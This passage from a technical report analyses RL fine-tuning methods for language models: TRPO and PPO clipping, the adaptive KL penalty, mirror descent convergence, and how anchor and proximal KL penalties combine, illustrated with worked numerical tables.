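Here $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value of the advantage, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. The two sides are equal at the previous policy, so an update that raises the right-hand side raises the true reward by at least as much. Maximizing the right-hand side in every round would therefore never make the policy worse.

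In practice $C$ is far too large. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 39,600 times $A_{\max}$, so a KL of 0.01 would cost 396 times the largest advantage, and the policy would hardly move. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) replaces the penalty with a limit:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\, A_{\text{old}}(s,a)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s))\big] \le \delta$$

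The expectations are taken over samples from the previous policy. The limit applies to the average KL across states because enforcing it in every state would be impractical. As a result, steady improvement is no longer strictly guaranteed. To find each update, the algorithm computes a direction from a linear approximation of the objective and a quadratic approximation of the KL, then searches along that direction for a suitable step.

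The 2015 experiments used a $\delta$ of 0.01 for every task, and TRPO learned to balance a pole and to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk. An older method with a fixed penalty coefficient did well at balancing and swimming but never learned to hop or walk forward, even after a search for its best step size. A fixed $\delta$ sets the same maximum KL in every round, whereas the steps that a fixed coefficient allows grow and shrink with the advantages, whose scale changes as the policy learns.

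### PPO's clipped objective

TRPO is complicated to implement, and it doesn't work with dropout or with a network that shares weights between the policy and the value function. Schulman and colleagues designed PPO to get similar stability from ordinary gradient steps. They found that taking many such steps on one batch with no limit often changed the policy destructively. Write $w$ for the probability ratio of a sampled action, $A$ for its estimated advantage and $\varepsilon$ for the clipping range. PPO maximizes the average over the batch of

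$$\min\big(w A,\ \mathrm{clip}(w,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ with $1-\varepsilon$ and any ratio above $1+\varepsilon$ with $1+\varepsilon$. The table shows the cases for $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and advantages of 1 and −1.

| Advantage | Ratio $w$ | $wA$ | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect of this sample's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
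| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Raises the action's probability |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Raises the action's probability |
| −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | Lowers the action's probability |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Lowers the action's probability |

The gradient vanishes only when the ratio has left the range in the direction that the advantage favours. If a good action has already become 1.5 times as likely, its gradient is zero. If it has become half as likely, perhaps because of gradients from other samples, its own gradient still pushes it back up. This correction depends on taking the minimum. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried clipping without the minimum in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* and found that it performed extremely poorly.

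At the start of a round every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect on the first gradient step. It matters only when the program takes further steps on the same batch.

### PPO's adaptive KL penalty

PPO also has a version that subtracts a multiple of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi)$ from the surrogate. In this report's notation the coefficient is $1/\eta$, and the program adjusts it after each round to keep the KL near a target $d_{\text{targ}}$. With $d$ for the KL it has just measured, the rule is:

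- If $d < d_{\text{targ}}/1.5$, halve the coefficient.
- If $d > 1.5\,d_{\text{targ}}$, double it.

With a target of 0.01, a KL of 0.02 doubles the coefficient, a KL of 0.005 halves it, and anything between 0.0067 and 0.015 leaves it unchanged. The new coefficient applies only from the next round, so a single update can overshoot the target. Schulman and colleagues found that this was rare and that the coefficient adapted quickly. Ziegler and colleagues' controller for the KL to the reference model adjusts its coefficient far more slowly.

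### How much the limit matters

Schulman and colleagues compared the options by training small networks on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds per task and a million time steps per run. They rescaled the scores on each task so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1, then averaged over the 21 runs.

| Limit on each update | Average score for each setting |
|---|---|
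| None | −0.39 |
| Clipping | 0.76 ($\varepsilon = 0.1$), 0.82 (0.2), 0.70 (0.3) |
| Adaptive KL penalty | 0.68 ($d_{\text{targ}} = 0.003$), 0.74 (0.01), 0.71 (0.03) |
| Fixed KL penalty | 0.62 (coefficient 0.3), 0.71 (1), 0.72 (3), 0.69 (10) |

With no limit, the average score is below that of a random policy because the trained policy ended up much worse than random on one task, half cheetah. Even the worst setting of any limit scored about one point higher than no limit. The best settings of the three limits differ by only 0.1. This is weak evidence for preferring one of them, because there are only three seeds per task and clipping's score ranges from 0.70 to 0.82 across its settings.

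*KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) compared the three limits again, using five seeds. On the easier tasks, the KL penalties scored about the same as clipping. On Ant, a four-legged robot, clipping reached an average return of 2,193, against 159 for the adaptive penalty and 16 for the fixed one. On Humanoid, clipping reached 660, against 553 and 342. Colletti and Holzinger chose each method's settings on three other tasks, so some of the gap may come from penalty settings that suited those tasks better than Ant or Humanoid.

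### Where repeated steps lead

These rules govern a single round. To see where many rounds lead, suppose that the program knows every reward exactly, can choose the policy's probabilities freely, and solves each round perfectly, with a KL penalty as the limit:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)$$

This is the mirror descent step. It has the same form as the objective with the anchor penalty, with $\pi_t$ in place of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $1/\eta$ in place of $\beta$, so its solution has the same form too:

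$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta\, r(x,y)}$$

The symbol $\propto$ means "proportional to", with a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Using advantages instead of rewards gives the same policy, since only differences in reward matter here too. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for single tokens, with advantages in the exponent.

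Because $\pi_t$ changes every round, the factors accumulate. The first round gives $\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\, e^{\eta r}$. The second multiplies this by $e^{\eta r}$ again, which gives $\pi_2 \propto \pi_0\, e^{2\eta r}$. After $t$ rounds,

$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{t\eta\, r(x,y)}$$

As $t$ grows, even a small advantage in reward outweighs any difference in starting probability, and the policy approaches one that gives only the highest-reward responses. This is true for every positive $\eta$, so the step size affects how many rounds training takes but not the policy it approaches.

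In the two-response example, A scores 1 and B scores 0, so each round multiplies the odds of A by $e^{\eta}$. The table gives the number of rounds A needs to reach a given probability.

| Step size $\eta$ | From 50% to 90% | From 50% to 99.9% | From 0.1% to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 220 | 691 | 1,382 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 70 | 139 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 14 |

With an anchor penalty and a $\beta$ of 0.455, A's probability under the best policy was 90% however long training lasted. Under mirror descent with a step size of 0.1, it passes 90% after 22 rounds and keeps rising. In general, $\pi_t$ is the best policy under an anchor penalty to $\pi_0$ with $\beta = 1/(t\eta)$, which shrinks toward zero as training continues. Tied responses and responses with zero starting probability therefore behave as they do under a shrinking $\beta$.

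Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, bound how quickly this happens. Let $r^*$ be the highest reward for a prompt, $p_t$ the probability that $\pi_t$ gives a response with that reward, and $J_t$ the expected reward of $\pi_t$. From the formula for the step, one can derive

$$\log\frac{p_{t+1}}{p_t} = \eta\,(r^* - J_{t+1}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1} \,\|\, \pi_t) \;\ge\; \eta\,(r^* - J_{t+1})$$

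Adding this up over $t$ rounds makes the intermediate probabilities cancel. The left-hand side becomes $\log(p_t/p_0)$, which is at most $\log(1/p_0)$. Expected reward never falls from one round to the next, so the last shortfall is no greater than the average one, and

$$r^* - J_t \;\le\; \frac{\log(1/p_0)}{\eta\, t}$$

Doubling $\eta$ halves the number of rounds needed to guarantee a given shortfall. This bound depends on the starting probability $p_0$ only through its logarithm, so reducing $p_0$ from 10% to 0.1% triples the bound. The inequality also implies that an exact mirror descent step never lowers $p_t$, the probability of the best responses.

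A real program can't compute the step directly, because it would have to sum over every possible response. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, avoid the sum by comparing two responses, $y$ and $y'$, to the same prompt. The unknown constant cancels, and the exact step satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right] = r(x,y) - r(x,y')$$

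REBEL uses least squares to train the policy to make the two sides match on pairs of sampled responses. If it could match them for every pair, it would carry out mirror descent exactly. TRPO and PPO approximate the same kind of step more loosely. With noisy estimates, clipping and a limited number of rounds, the KL limit on each update can also affect the final policy.

### How small steps accumulate

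Every ratio starts again from 1 in each round, so small changes can multiply over a training run. The InstructGPT run had about 500 rounds. Suppose a response becomes 1.2 times as likely in each of 50 rounds. Each ratio stays within the usual clipping range, but the response ends up $1.2^{50}$, or about 9,100, times as likely, so one that started at 0.01% can reach 91%. Similarly, 50 rounds at a ratio of 0.8 make a response about 70,000 times less likely.

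PPO for language models usually applies the range to each token separately, which allows still more movement. If all 20 tokens of a short response become 1.2 times as likely in one round, the response becomes 38 times as likely.

The KL divergence between the final policy and the starting policy can be much larger than the sum of the KLs of the individual updates. In the two-response example with a step size of 0.1, the first round moves the policy by 0.00125 nats. Over the 22 rounds that raise the probability of A from 50% to 90%, the KLs of the individual rounds add up to about 0.02 nats. The KL between the final policy and the starting policy is 0.37 nats, 18 times as much.

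The total is larger because KL grows roughly with the square of the distance when distances are small. For example, if a robot draws its action from a bell curve with a fixed width, a KL of 0.02, which one PPO round produced in the hopping task, corresponds to moving the centre by 0.2 standard deviations. After 50 such moves in the same direction, the centre is 10 standard deviations away and the KL from the starting policy is 50 nats, although the KLs of the individual rounds sum to 1. If the moves go in different directions, they partly cancel and the total is smaller.

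### Clipping does not bound the ratio

The calculation so far assumes that each ratio stays within its range. TRPO checks the KL before it accepts a step, but PPO only stops a sample's term in the objective from improving further once its ratio is outside the range. The ratio can still leave the range for several reasons.

First, a gradient step can carry the ratio well past the edge before clipping has any effect. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* finds that the gradients of tokens with a negative advantage often grow as the ratio approaches the edge. The gradient for the token's logit, the score from which the model computes its probability, has size $|A|\,\pi(1-\pi)/\pi_{\text{old}}$. If a token's probability was 90% at the start of the round, this size is initially $0.1\,|A|$. It rises to $0.22\,|A|$ by the time the probability has fallen to 72%, where clipping begins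 and removes the incentive to lower the probability further.

Second, updates from other samples can move a clipped sample's ratio further out of range. All samples share the same weights, so a step that raises one action's probability can raise another's, and optimizers with momentum keep moving in the direction of earlier gradients. Wang and colleagues prove that a clipped sample's ratio moves further out if the gradient of the whole batch points that way and the step is small enough. In their check of a million samples from benchmark tasks, this condition held in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task. On almost all the tasks, the largest ratios exceeded 4, although the upper edge of the range was 1.2.

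Third, the program checks the ratio only for the sampled action. Suppose the previous policy gave three tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, and the sample contains the first. A new policy that gives them 50%, 49.9999% and 0.0001% has a ratio of 1 for that sample, but the KL from the previous policy is 2.9 nats. As the last probability approaches zero, the KL grows without limit. Wang and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever there are at least three actions, and a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each position.

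There is some evidence of the same problem in language models. Rane and colleagues trained a model with one billion parameters and measured the average absolute logarithm of the ratio over the tokens in a batch. The clipping range was −0.22 to 0.18 on the log scale. With PPO, the average was about 0.3 to 0.5 late in training, so either a typical token was outside the range or some tokens were far outside it. With group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipping but calculates advantages by comparing several responses to the same prompt, the average was mostly between 5 and 13, where 5 corresponds to a factor of about 150. Clipping alone therefore failed to keep the policy near the previous one in the GRPO runs. This result doesn't show that GRPO generally moves the policy this far, because the runs compared only two responses per prompt and differed from the PPO runs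 in several other ways.

Gao and colleagues add that clipping applies the same range to every sample. A limit on the average KL allows a large change in one place if the policy changes little elsewhere, which may help when a few tokens need a large correction.

### The clipped gradient as a KL penalty

Colletti and Holzinger show that PPO's clipped objective has the same gradient as a surrogate with a KL term, provided that the KL coefficient is different for each sample. Researchers have usually treated clipping and KL penalties as alternatives.

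A program can estimate $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi)$ from samples by averaging $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ and adding a constant that doesn't affect the gradient. Subtracting a penalty with coefficient $c$ therefore adds $c \log \pi(a \mid s)$ to the objective for each sample:

$$w A + c \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The gradient of $w$ is $w\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$, so the gradient of the whole expression is

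$$(w A + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Setting $c = -wA$ for samples where clipping removes the gradient, and $c = 0$ for all others, makes the bracket zero for the first group and $wA$ for the second, as in PPO. The program recalculates $c$ at every step but treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient equals PPO's except when a ratio is exactly at the edge of the range, where the clipped objective has a kink. On all seven tasks in the 2026 comparison, the two versions finished with the same average returns.

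The identity is correct, but it doesn't always give a KL penalty, which needs a positive $c$. In the case from the table with an advantage of 1 and a ratio of 1.5, $c$ is −1.5, so the term rewards distance from the previous policy, as measured by this estimate. With an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 0.5, $c$ is 0.5, which is the right sign for a penalty. In both cases, $c$ is just the value that cancels the sample's gradient.

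A penalty also pulls the policy back more strongly the further it moves, whereas a clipped sample doesn't pull it back at all. To address this, Wang and colleagues changed PPO to reverse the incentive for samples that have gone too far, and to identify those samples by the KL divergence instead of the ratio. Their version learned faster than PPO and reached better final performance on their benchmarks.

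Colletti and Holzinger use the identity to explain why clipping did better on Ant and Humanoid. A single coefficient large enough to restrain a few samples with extreme ratios also restrains the many that don't need it, while clipping affects only samples outside the range. This explanation is plausible, but their experiment didn't separate it from the choice of settings. The KL in the identity measures distance from the previous policy, so the result gives no reason to expect clipping to keep a model near its original reference.

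## Where does training end when both are applied?

Under ideal conditions, training with both an anchor penalty and a proximal penalty ends at $\pi^*$, the best policy under the anchor penalty alone. The step size affects only how many rounds this takes. "Ideal" again means known rewards, freely chosen probabilities and exact steps. The round is now

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)$$

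Once the policy stops changing, the proximal penalty and its gradient are both zero, as in the two-response example. The policy must therefore maximize reward minus the anchor penalty, and $\pi^*$ is the only policy that does. This doesn't prove that training ever reaches $\pi^*$, or show how fast, because both require solving the update step.

### Solving the combined step

The two penalties merge into one. For any response, the weighted sum of the two log-ratios is

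$$\beta \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_t} = \Big(\beta + \frac{1}{\eta}\Big)\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,w}\;\pi_t^{\,1-w}}, \qquad w = \frac{\eta\beta}{1+\eta\beta}$$

Apart from a constant, the two penalties therefore equal a single KL penalty with coefficient $\beta + 1/\eta$. It measures distance from a weighted geometric average of the reference model and the previous policy. The formula for the best policy under one penalty then gives

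$$\pi_{t+1} \;\propto\; \big[\pi_t\;\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\eta\beta}\;e^{\eta r}\big]^{\frac{1}{1+\eta\beta}}$$

*A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) calls this update magnetic mirror descent and the fixed policy the "magnet". Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the ordinary mirror descent step. In the limit $\eta \to \infty$, a single update reaches $\pi^*$.

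*Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) describes an update of this kind as an interpolation on the log scale. Since $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, the formula above is the same as

$$\pi_{t+1} \;\propto\; \pi_t^{\,1-w}\,(\pi^*)^{\,w}$$

Each round covers the same fraction $w$ of the remaining distance to $\pi^*$, measured in log-probabilities. With $\beta = \eta = 1$, that fraction is one half.

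### The recurrence

If training starts from the reference model, a single number per round describes the policy. Suppose $\pi_t \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{u_t r}$, with $u_0 = 0$ at the start. Substituting this into the update gives $\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{u_{t+1} r}$ with

$$u_{t+1} = \frac{u_t + \eta}{1+\eta\beta}$$

The number $u_t$ measures how strongly the reward has reweighted the reference model so far. It stops changing only at $1/\beta$, whatever the value of $\eta$. The remaining gap obeys

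$$\frac{1}{\beta} - u_{t+1} = \frac{1}{1+\eta\beta}\Big(\frac{1}{\beta} - u_t\Big), \qquad\text{so}\qquad u_t = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(1 - \frac{1}{(1+\eta\beta)^t}\Big)$$

A run that starts at the reference model approaches $\pi^*$ without overshooting it. Without the KL penalty to the reference model, the recurrence is $u_{t+1} = u_t + \eta$, so $u_t$ grows without bound.

### Three responses

For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, so the best response is the least likely. The policy that maximizes expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.400, 0.389 and 0.211 when $\beta = 1$, and 0.004, 0.084 and 0.912 when $\beta = 0.25$.

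The table compares two runs with $\eta = 1$, one without an anchor and one with $\beta = 1$.

| Round | $u_t$, no anchor | A, B, C | $u_t$, anchor | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.700, 0.250, 0.050 | 0 | 0.700, 0.250, 0.050 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.400, 0.389, 0.211 | 0.5 | 0.561, 0.330, 0.109 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.133, 0.350, 0.517 | 0.75 | 0.482, 0.364, 0.154 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.027, 0.194, 0.779 | 0.875 | 0.441, 0.378, 0.181 |
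| 4 | 4 | 0.004, 0.084, 0.912 | 0.9375 | 0.421, 0.384, 0.196 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.0000, 0.0002, 0.9998 | 0.999 | 0.401, 0.388, 0.211 |
| Limit | ∞ | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.400, 0.389, 0.211 |

After the first round without an anchor, the policy exactly equals the anchored optimum for $\beta = 1$, and after the fourth it equals the one for $\beta = 0.25$. The run without an anchor continues past these policies, while an anchored run converges to the one for its $\beta$.

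The next table keeps $\beta = 1$ and changes the step size. Each cell gives $u_t$ and the probability of C.

| Round | $\eta = 0.1$ | $\eta = 1$ | $\eta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091, 5.8% | 0.500, 10.9% | 0.909, 18.9% |
| 2 | 0.174, 6.6% | 0.750, 15.4% | 0.992, 20.9% |
| 3 | 0.249, 7.5% | 0.875, 18.1% | 0.999, 21.1% |
| 10 | 0.614, 12.8% | 0.999, 21.1% | 1.000, 21.1% |
| 50 | 0.991, 20.9% | 1.000, 21.1% | 1.000, 21.1% |
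| Limit | 1, 21.1% | 1, 21.1% | 1, 21.1% |

Closing 99% of the gap in $u$ takes 49 rounds at the smallest step size, 7 at the middle one and 2 at the largest. All three runs pass through policies from the same family and end at the same policy.

Changing $\beta$ changes both where training ends and how fast it gets there. With $\eta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, $u_t$ goes 0, 0.8, 1.44, 1.95, … and approaches 4. Closing 99% of the gap takes 21 rounds instead of 7.

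The starting policy doesn't affect the end point either, as long as it gives every response some probability. Suppose a developer runs four rounds without an anchor, which brings the probability of C to 0.912, and then adds an anchor with $\beta = 1$. Over the next three rounds, $u$ falls from 4 to 2.5, 1.75 and 1.375, and the probability of C falls to 0.665, 0.436 and 0.317. They eventually approach 1 and 0.211. Expected reward drops from 1.91 to 0.81 over the whole process, although every step improves the anchored objective. The proximal penalty slows this movement toward the reference model just as it would slow movement away from it.

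### Fixed and moving penalties in the literature

Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019) analyse the two kinds of penalty separately in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*. A Markov decision process is the standard model of sequential choice, in which each action earns a reward and leads to a new situation. They first subtract a fixed convex function of the policy from the reward in every situation. The anchor penalty is one such function. This new problem has a unique best policy, which generally differs from the best policy for the original problem.

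If the fixed function always lies between $L$ and $U$, this policy loses at most $(U-L)/(1-\gamma)$ in original reward, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For a single prompt with whole responses as actions, $\gamma$ can be zero. The anchor penalty then lies between 0 and $\beta\log(1/\pi_{\min})$, where $\pi_{\min}$ is the reference model's smallest probability. In the three-response example, the bound is $3.0\,\beta$. With $\beta = 0.25$, the bound is 0.75 and the actual loss is 0.09. With $\beta = 1$, the actual loss is 1.19, and the bound of 3.0 is useless because no policy can lose more than 2.

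Geist and colleagues then replace the fixed function with a divergence from the previous policy, explicitly to find the best policy for the original problem. They place TRPO in this second group, although it uses a limit instead of a penalty. They prove that the average shortfall over $K$ rounds falls in proportion to $1/K$. They acknowledge that, with exact calculations, the same methods converge geometrically without the divergence, so the proximal penalty only slows them down. Its benefit, which they describe as empirical, is stability when the calculations are approximate. They mention that some methods use both penalties but leave that case open.

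Sokota and colleagues analyse the combination. Their interest was in two-player zero-sum games such as poker, where the best policy for one player depends on what the other does. Gradient methods without a magnet can circle forever in such games. With a magnet of strength $\beta$, they prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{(1+\eta\beta)^{t}}\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

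In a game, $\pi^*$ is both players' policies at the regularized equilibrium, where neither player can improve its penalized objective by changing only its own policy. The theorem requires $\eta \le \beta/L^2$, where $L$ now measures how strongly each player's rewards change when the policies change. A fixed reward doesn't depend on the policies, so $L$ is zero and any positive step size works, as in the recurrence.

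In the three-response example with $\beta = \eta = 1$, the theorem guarantees that this KL at least halves each round. It falls by a factor of about four each round, from 0.252 to 0.068, 0.018 and 0.004, because near the end point the KL is proportional to the square of the gap in $u$, and the gap halves each round.

Game researchers have to distinguish the two penalties because they usually want the unpenalized equilibrium. *NashDreamer* (2026) uses the combined update, with PPO-style clipping in place of the proximal penalty. It notes that players trained with a fixed magnet converge to the regularized equilibrium, where an ideal opponent can always win something against them. In small games, Sokota and colleagues tried weakening the magnet over time and letting it slowly follow the current policy. Both remedies brought the players close to the unpenalized equilibrium. In the ideal case,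 no constant step size could do the same while the magnet stayed fixed.

### Comparing the convergence rates

*Policy Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, 2021) analyzes an update with a KL penalty to the current policy and an optional fixed regularizer, which can be a KL penalty to the initial policy. With such a regularizer and a large enough constant step size, the shortfall on the regularized objective shrinks geometrically. Without a regularizer, the bound on the shortfall after $t$ updates with step size $\eta$ is of order $1/(\eta t)$, like the earlier bound for mirror descent.

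For a single prompt, the guarantees compare as follows, where, as before, $p_0$ is the starting probability of a highest-reward response and $r^* - J_t$ is the shortfall in expected reward.

| | Anchor and proximal penalty | Proximal penalty only |
|---|---|---|
| End point | $\pi^*$ | Highest-reward responses only |
| Quantity that the guarantee bounds | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_t)$ | $r^* - J_t$ |
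| Bound after $t$ rounds | $(1+\eta\beta)^{-t}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ | $\log(1/p_0)/(\eta t)$ |
| Shortfall in reward at the end | Up to $\beta\log(1/p_0)$ | Zero |

In the ideal setting, an anchor never raises expected reward faster. For the same step size, $(u_t+\eta)/(1+\eta\beta)$ is always smaller than $u_t+\eta$, and expected reward rises with $u$. The anchored policy therefore has the lower expected reward after every round, unless all responses score the same. After four rounds of the example, expected reward is 0.78 with the anchor and 1.91 without it. The anchored run converges geometrically, which is faster than $1/(\eta t)$, but to a policy closer to where it started.

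A smaller penalty coefficient $\beta$ brings the end point nearer to the maximum reward but slows convergence. With $\eta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.01$, for example, the gap in $u$ takes 70 rounds to halve. For the bound in the table to guarantee a final shortfall of at most $\epsilon$, $\beta$ must be at most $\epsilon/\log(1/p_0)$. Huang and colleagues likewise note that $\beta$ must shrink in proportion to the shortfall one accepts.

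Lan's results for estimated rewards show the same trade-off. The number of samples needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the optimum is of order $1/(\beta\epsilon)$ with the regularizer and $1/\epsilon^2$ without it. If $\beta$ has to be proportional to $\epsilon$, both are of order $1/\epsilon^2$.

The $1/(\eta t)$ bound is also a worst case, because it has to cover every possible set of reward differences. After ten rounds without an anchor, the bound on the shortfall in the example is 0.30, but the actual shortfall is 0.0002. C scores one point more than B, so each round multiplies the odds of B against C by $e^{-1}$, and this run too eventually converges geometrically. If B scored 1.99, its odds against C would fall by only 1% per round, but choosing B instead of C would lower the reward by only 0.01.

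Geometric convergence to the maximum reward does not require an anchor either. Without one, $u_t$ is the sum of the step sizes so far. If $\eta$ starts at 1 and doubles every round, $u_t$ runs 1, 3, 7, 15, and the bound on the shortfall roughly halves each time. *On the Convergence of Policy in Unregularized Policy Mirror Descent* (Lin, 2022) cites earlier work that attributes geometric rates to exponentially growing step sizes rather than to regularization. Lan's method also reaches the unregularized optimum at a geometric rate, by combining both penalties and shrinking the anchor coefficient toward zero.

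### When the penalty is part of the reward

In the RLHF round described earlier, the program deducts the anchor penalty from each response's score before it updates the policy. The penalty then depends on the log-ratio at the start of the round and stays fixed while the policy moves. Sokota and colleagues prove that a mirror descent step on this penalized reward is identical to the combined step, but with the smaller step size

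$$\bar\eta = \frac{\eta}{1+\eta\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, a step size of 0.5 on the penalized reward has the same effect as a step size of 1 in the combined update.

This equivalence covers only values of $\bar\eta$ below $1/\beta$, because $\eta/(1+\eta\beta)$ never reaches that value. Above $1/\beta$, not every step size leads to $\pi^*$. The penalty is computed before the policy moves and stays fixed during the round, so it can't restrain that move, and each step multiplies the gap in $u$ by $1-\bar\eta\beta$. For $\beta = 1$ and $\bar\eta = 1.5$, $u$ runs 0, 1.5, 0.75, 1.125 and settles at 1 after overshooting. For $\bar\eta = 3$, it runs 0, 3, −3, 9, with ever larger swings, and a negative $u$ means that the policy favours the worst responses.

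Training on the penalized reward therefore reaches $\pi^*$ only if $\bar\eta$ is below $2/\beta$. This condition is unlikely to matter at typical settings. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the threshold is 100. At that step size, a difference of 0.1 in penalized reward between two responses would multiply the odds of one over the other by 22,000 in a single round.

### What the result assumes

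An exact step requires the normalizing constant $Z_t(x)$, which, with no anchor, is the average of $e^{\eta r}$ over the previous policy's responses. A few samples estimate it poorly when $\eta$ is large. The developers of the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models avoided this problem by replacing $\frac{1}{\eta}\log Z_t$ with the average reward, a method studied in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). In the first round of the three-response example, the average reward is 0.35, while the exact value of $\frac{1}{\eta}\log Z_t$ is 0.37 for $\eta = 0.1$ and 0.56 for $\eta = 1$, so the approximation is good only for small steps.

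Xu and colleagues prove that this method exactly solves a different problem, which adds a penalty on movement from the previous policy. This second penalty is a χ² divergence, the average squared difference between the probability ratio and 1. With it, the policies no longer have the form $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{ur}$, and the recurrence doesn't apply. But the extra penalty also vanishes when the policy stops changing, so it should change the policies along the way but not where training ends.

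The same reasoning applies to PPO's KL penalty, which puts the previous policy first in the KL divergence, while the closed form above requires the new policy first. Sokota and colleagues cite an earlier comparison on simulated robots in which the two orders performed similarly.

The example treats a whole response as one action, but language models choose one token at a time. *Bellman Policy Optimization* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives the mirror descent step token by token, with advantages under the previous policy in the exponent. The paper proves that this step has the same solution as a whole-response objective with an extra KL term at every token, so the token-level step isn't exactly $\pi_t\,e^{\eta r}$. The extra terms shrink with the square of the step size. The anchored optimum does carry over to tokens. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*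 (2025) shows that the best policy at each step reweights the reference by the exponential of the action's value, if that value includes future penalties.

The least realistic assumption is probably that the program can solve each round. Real training takes a few gradient steps on a network that uses the same weights for every prompt. Huang and colleagues show that gradient steps can fail even with one prompt, a separate parameter for each response and exact gradients. In their example, gradient ascent on the reward, with or without an anchor penalty, first drives the probability of the best response close to zero and then stalls for an exponentially long time. Exact combined steps from the reference model can't cause this, because $u_t$ rises every round and the probability of the best response rises with it.

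Finally, the reward must be fixed as well as known. If it depends on the policy, as it does in a game, whether training converges at all can depend on the KL penalty to the reference model. If the reward is fixed but wrong, training still converges to $\pi^*$ for the wrong reward, and smaller steps only make it take longer.

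## How do PPO and GRPO implementations combine the two?

PPO-based RLHF usually subtracts the KL penalty to the reference model from the reward before it computes advantages, so the penalty is part of the clipped objective. GRPO subtracts the penalty as a separate term, outside the clipping. Developers use both methods to maximize reward minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ while limiting each update. But the methods' gradients differ, and GRPO's usual penalty term doesn't have the gradient of that KL divergence.

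### One PPO update in order

The program samples a batch of responses and records the probability of every token. The reference model then evaluates the same text, which gives each token a log-ratio:

$$\ell_t = \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Next, the program subtracts the penalty from each token's reward, so the reward $r_t$ of token $t$ becomes $r_t - \beta\,\ell_t$ (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*). The reward model's score arrives only at the last token, so the reward for every earlier token consists only of the penalty.

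The table follows a response of three tokens with a score of 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.1. The advantage here is the sum of the remaining rewards minus the value function's prediction of that sum. (Many systems blend sampled rewards with predictions instead.)

| Token | $\ell_t$ | Reward after penalty | Sum to the end | Predicted sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
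| 2 | −0.2 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

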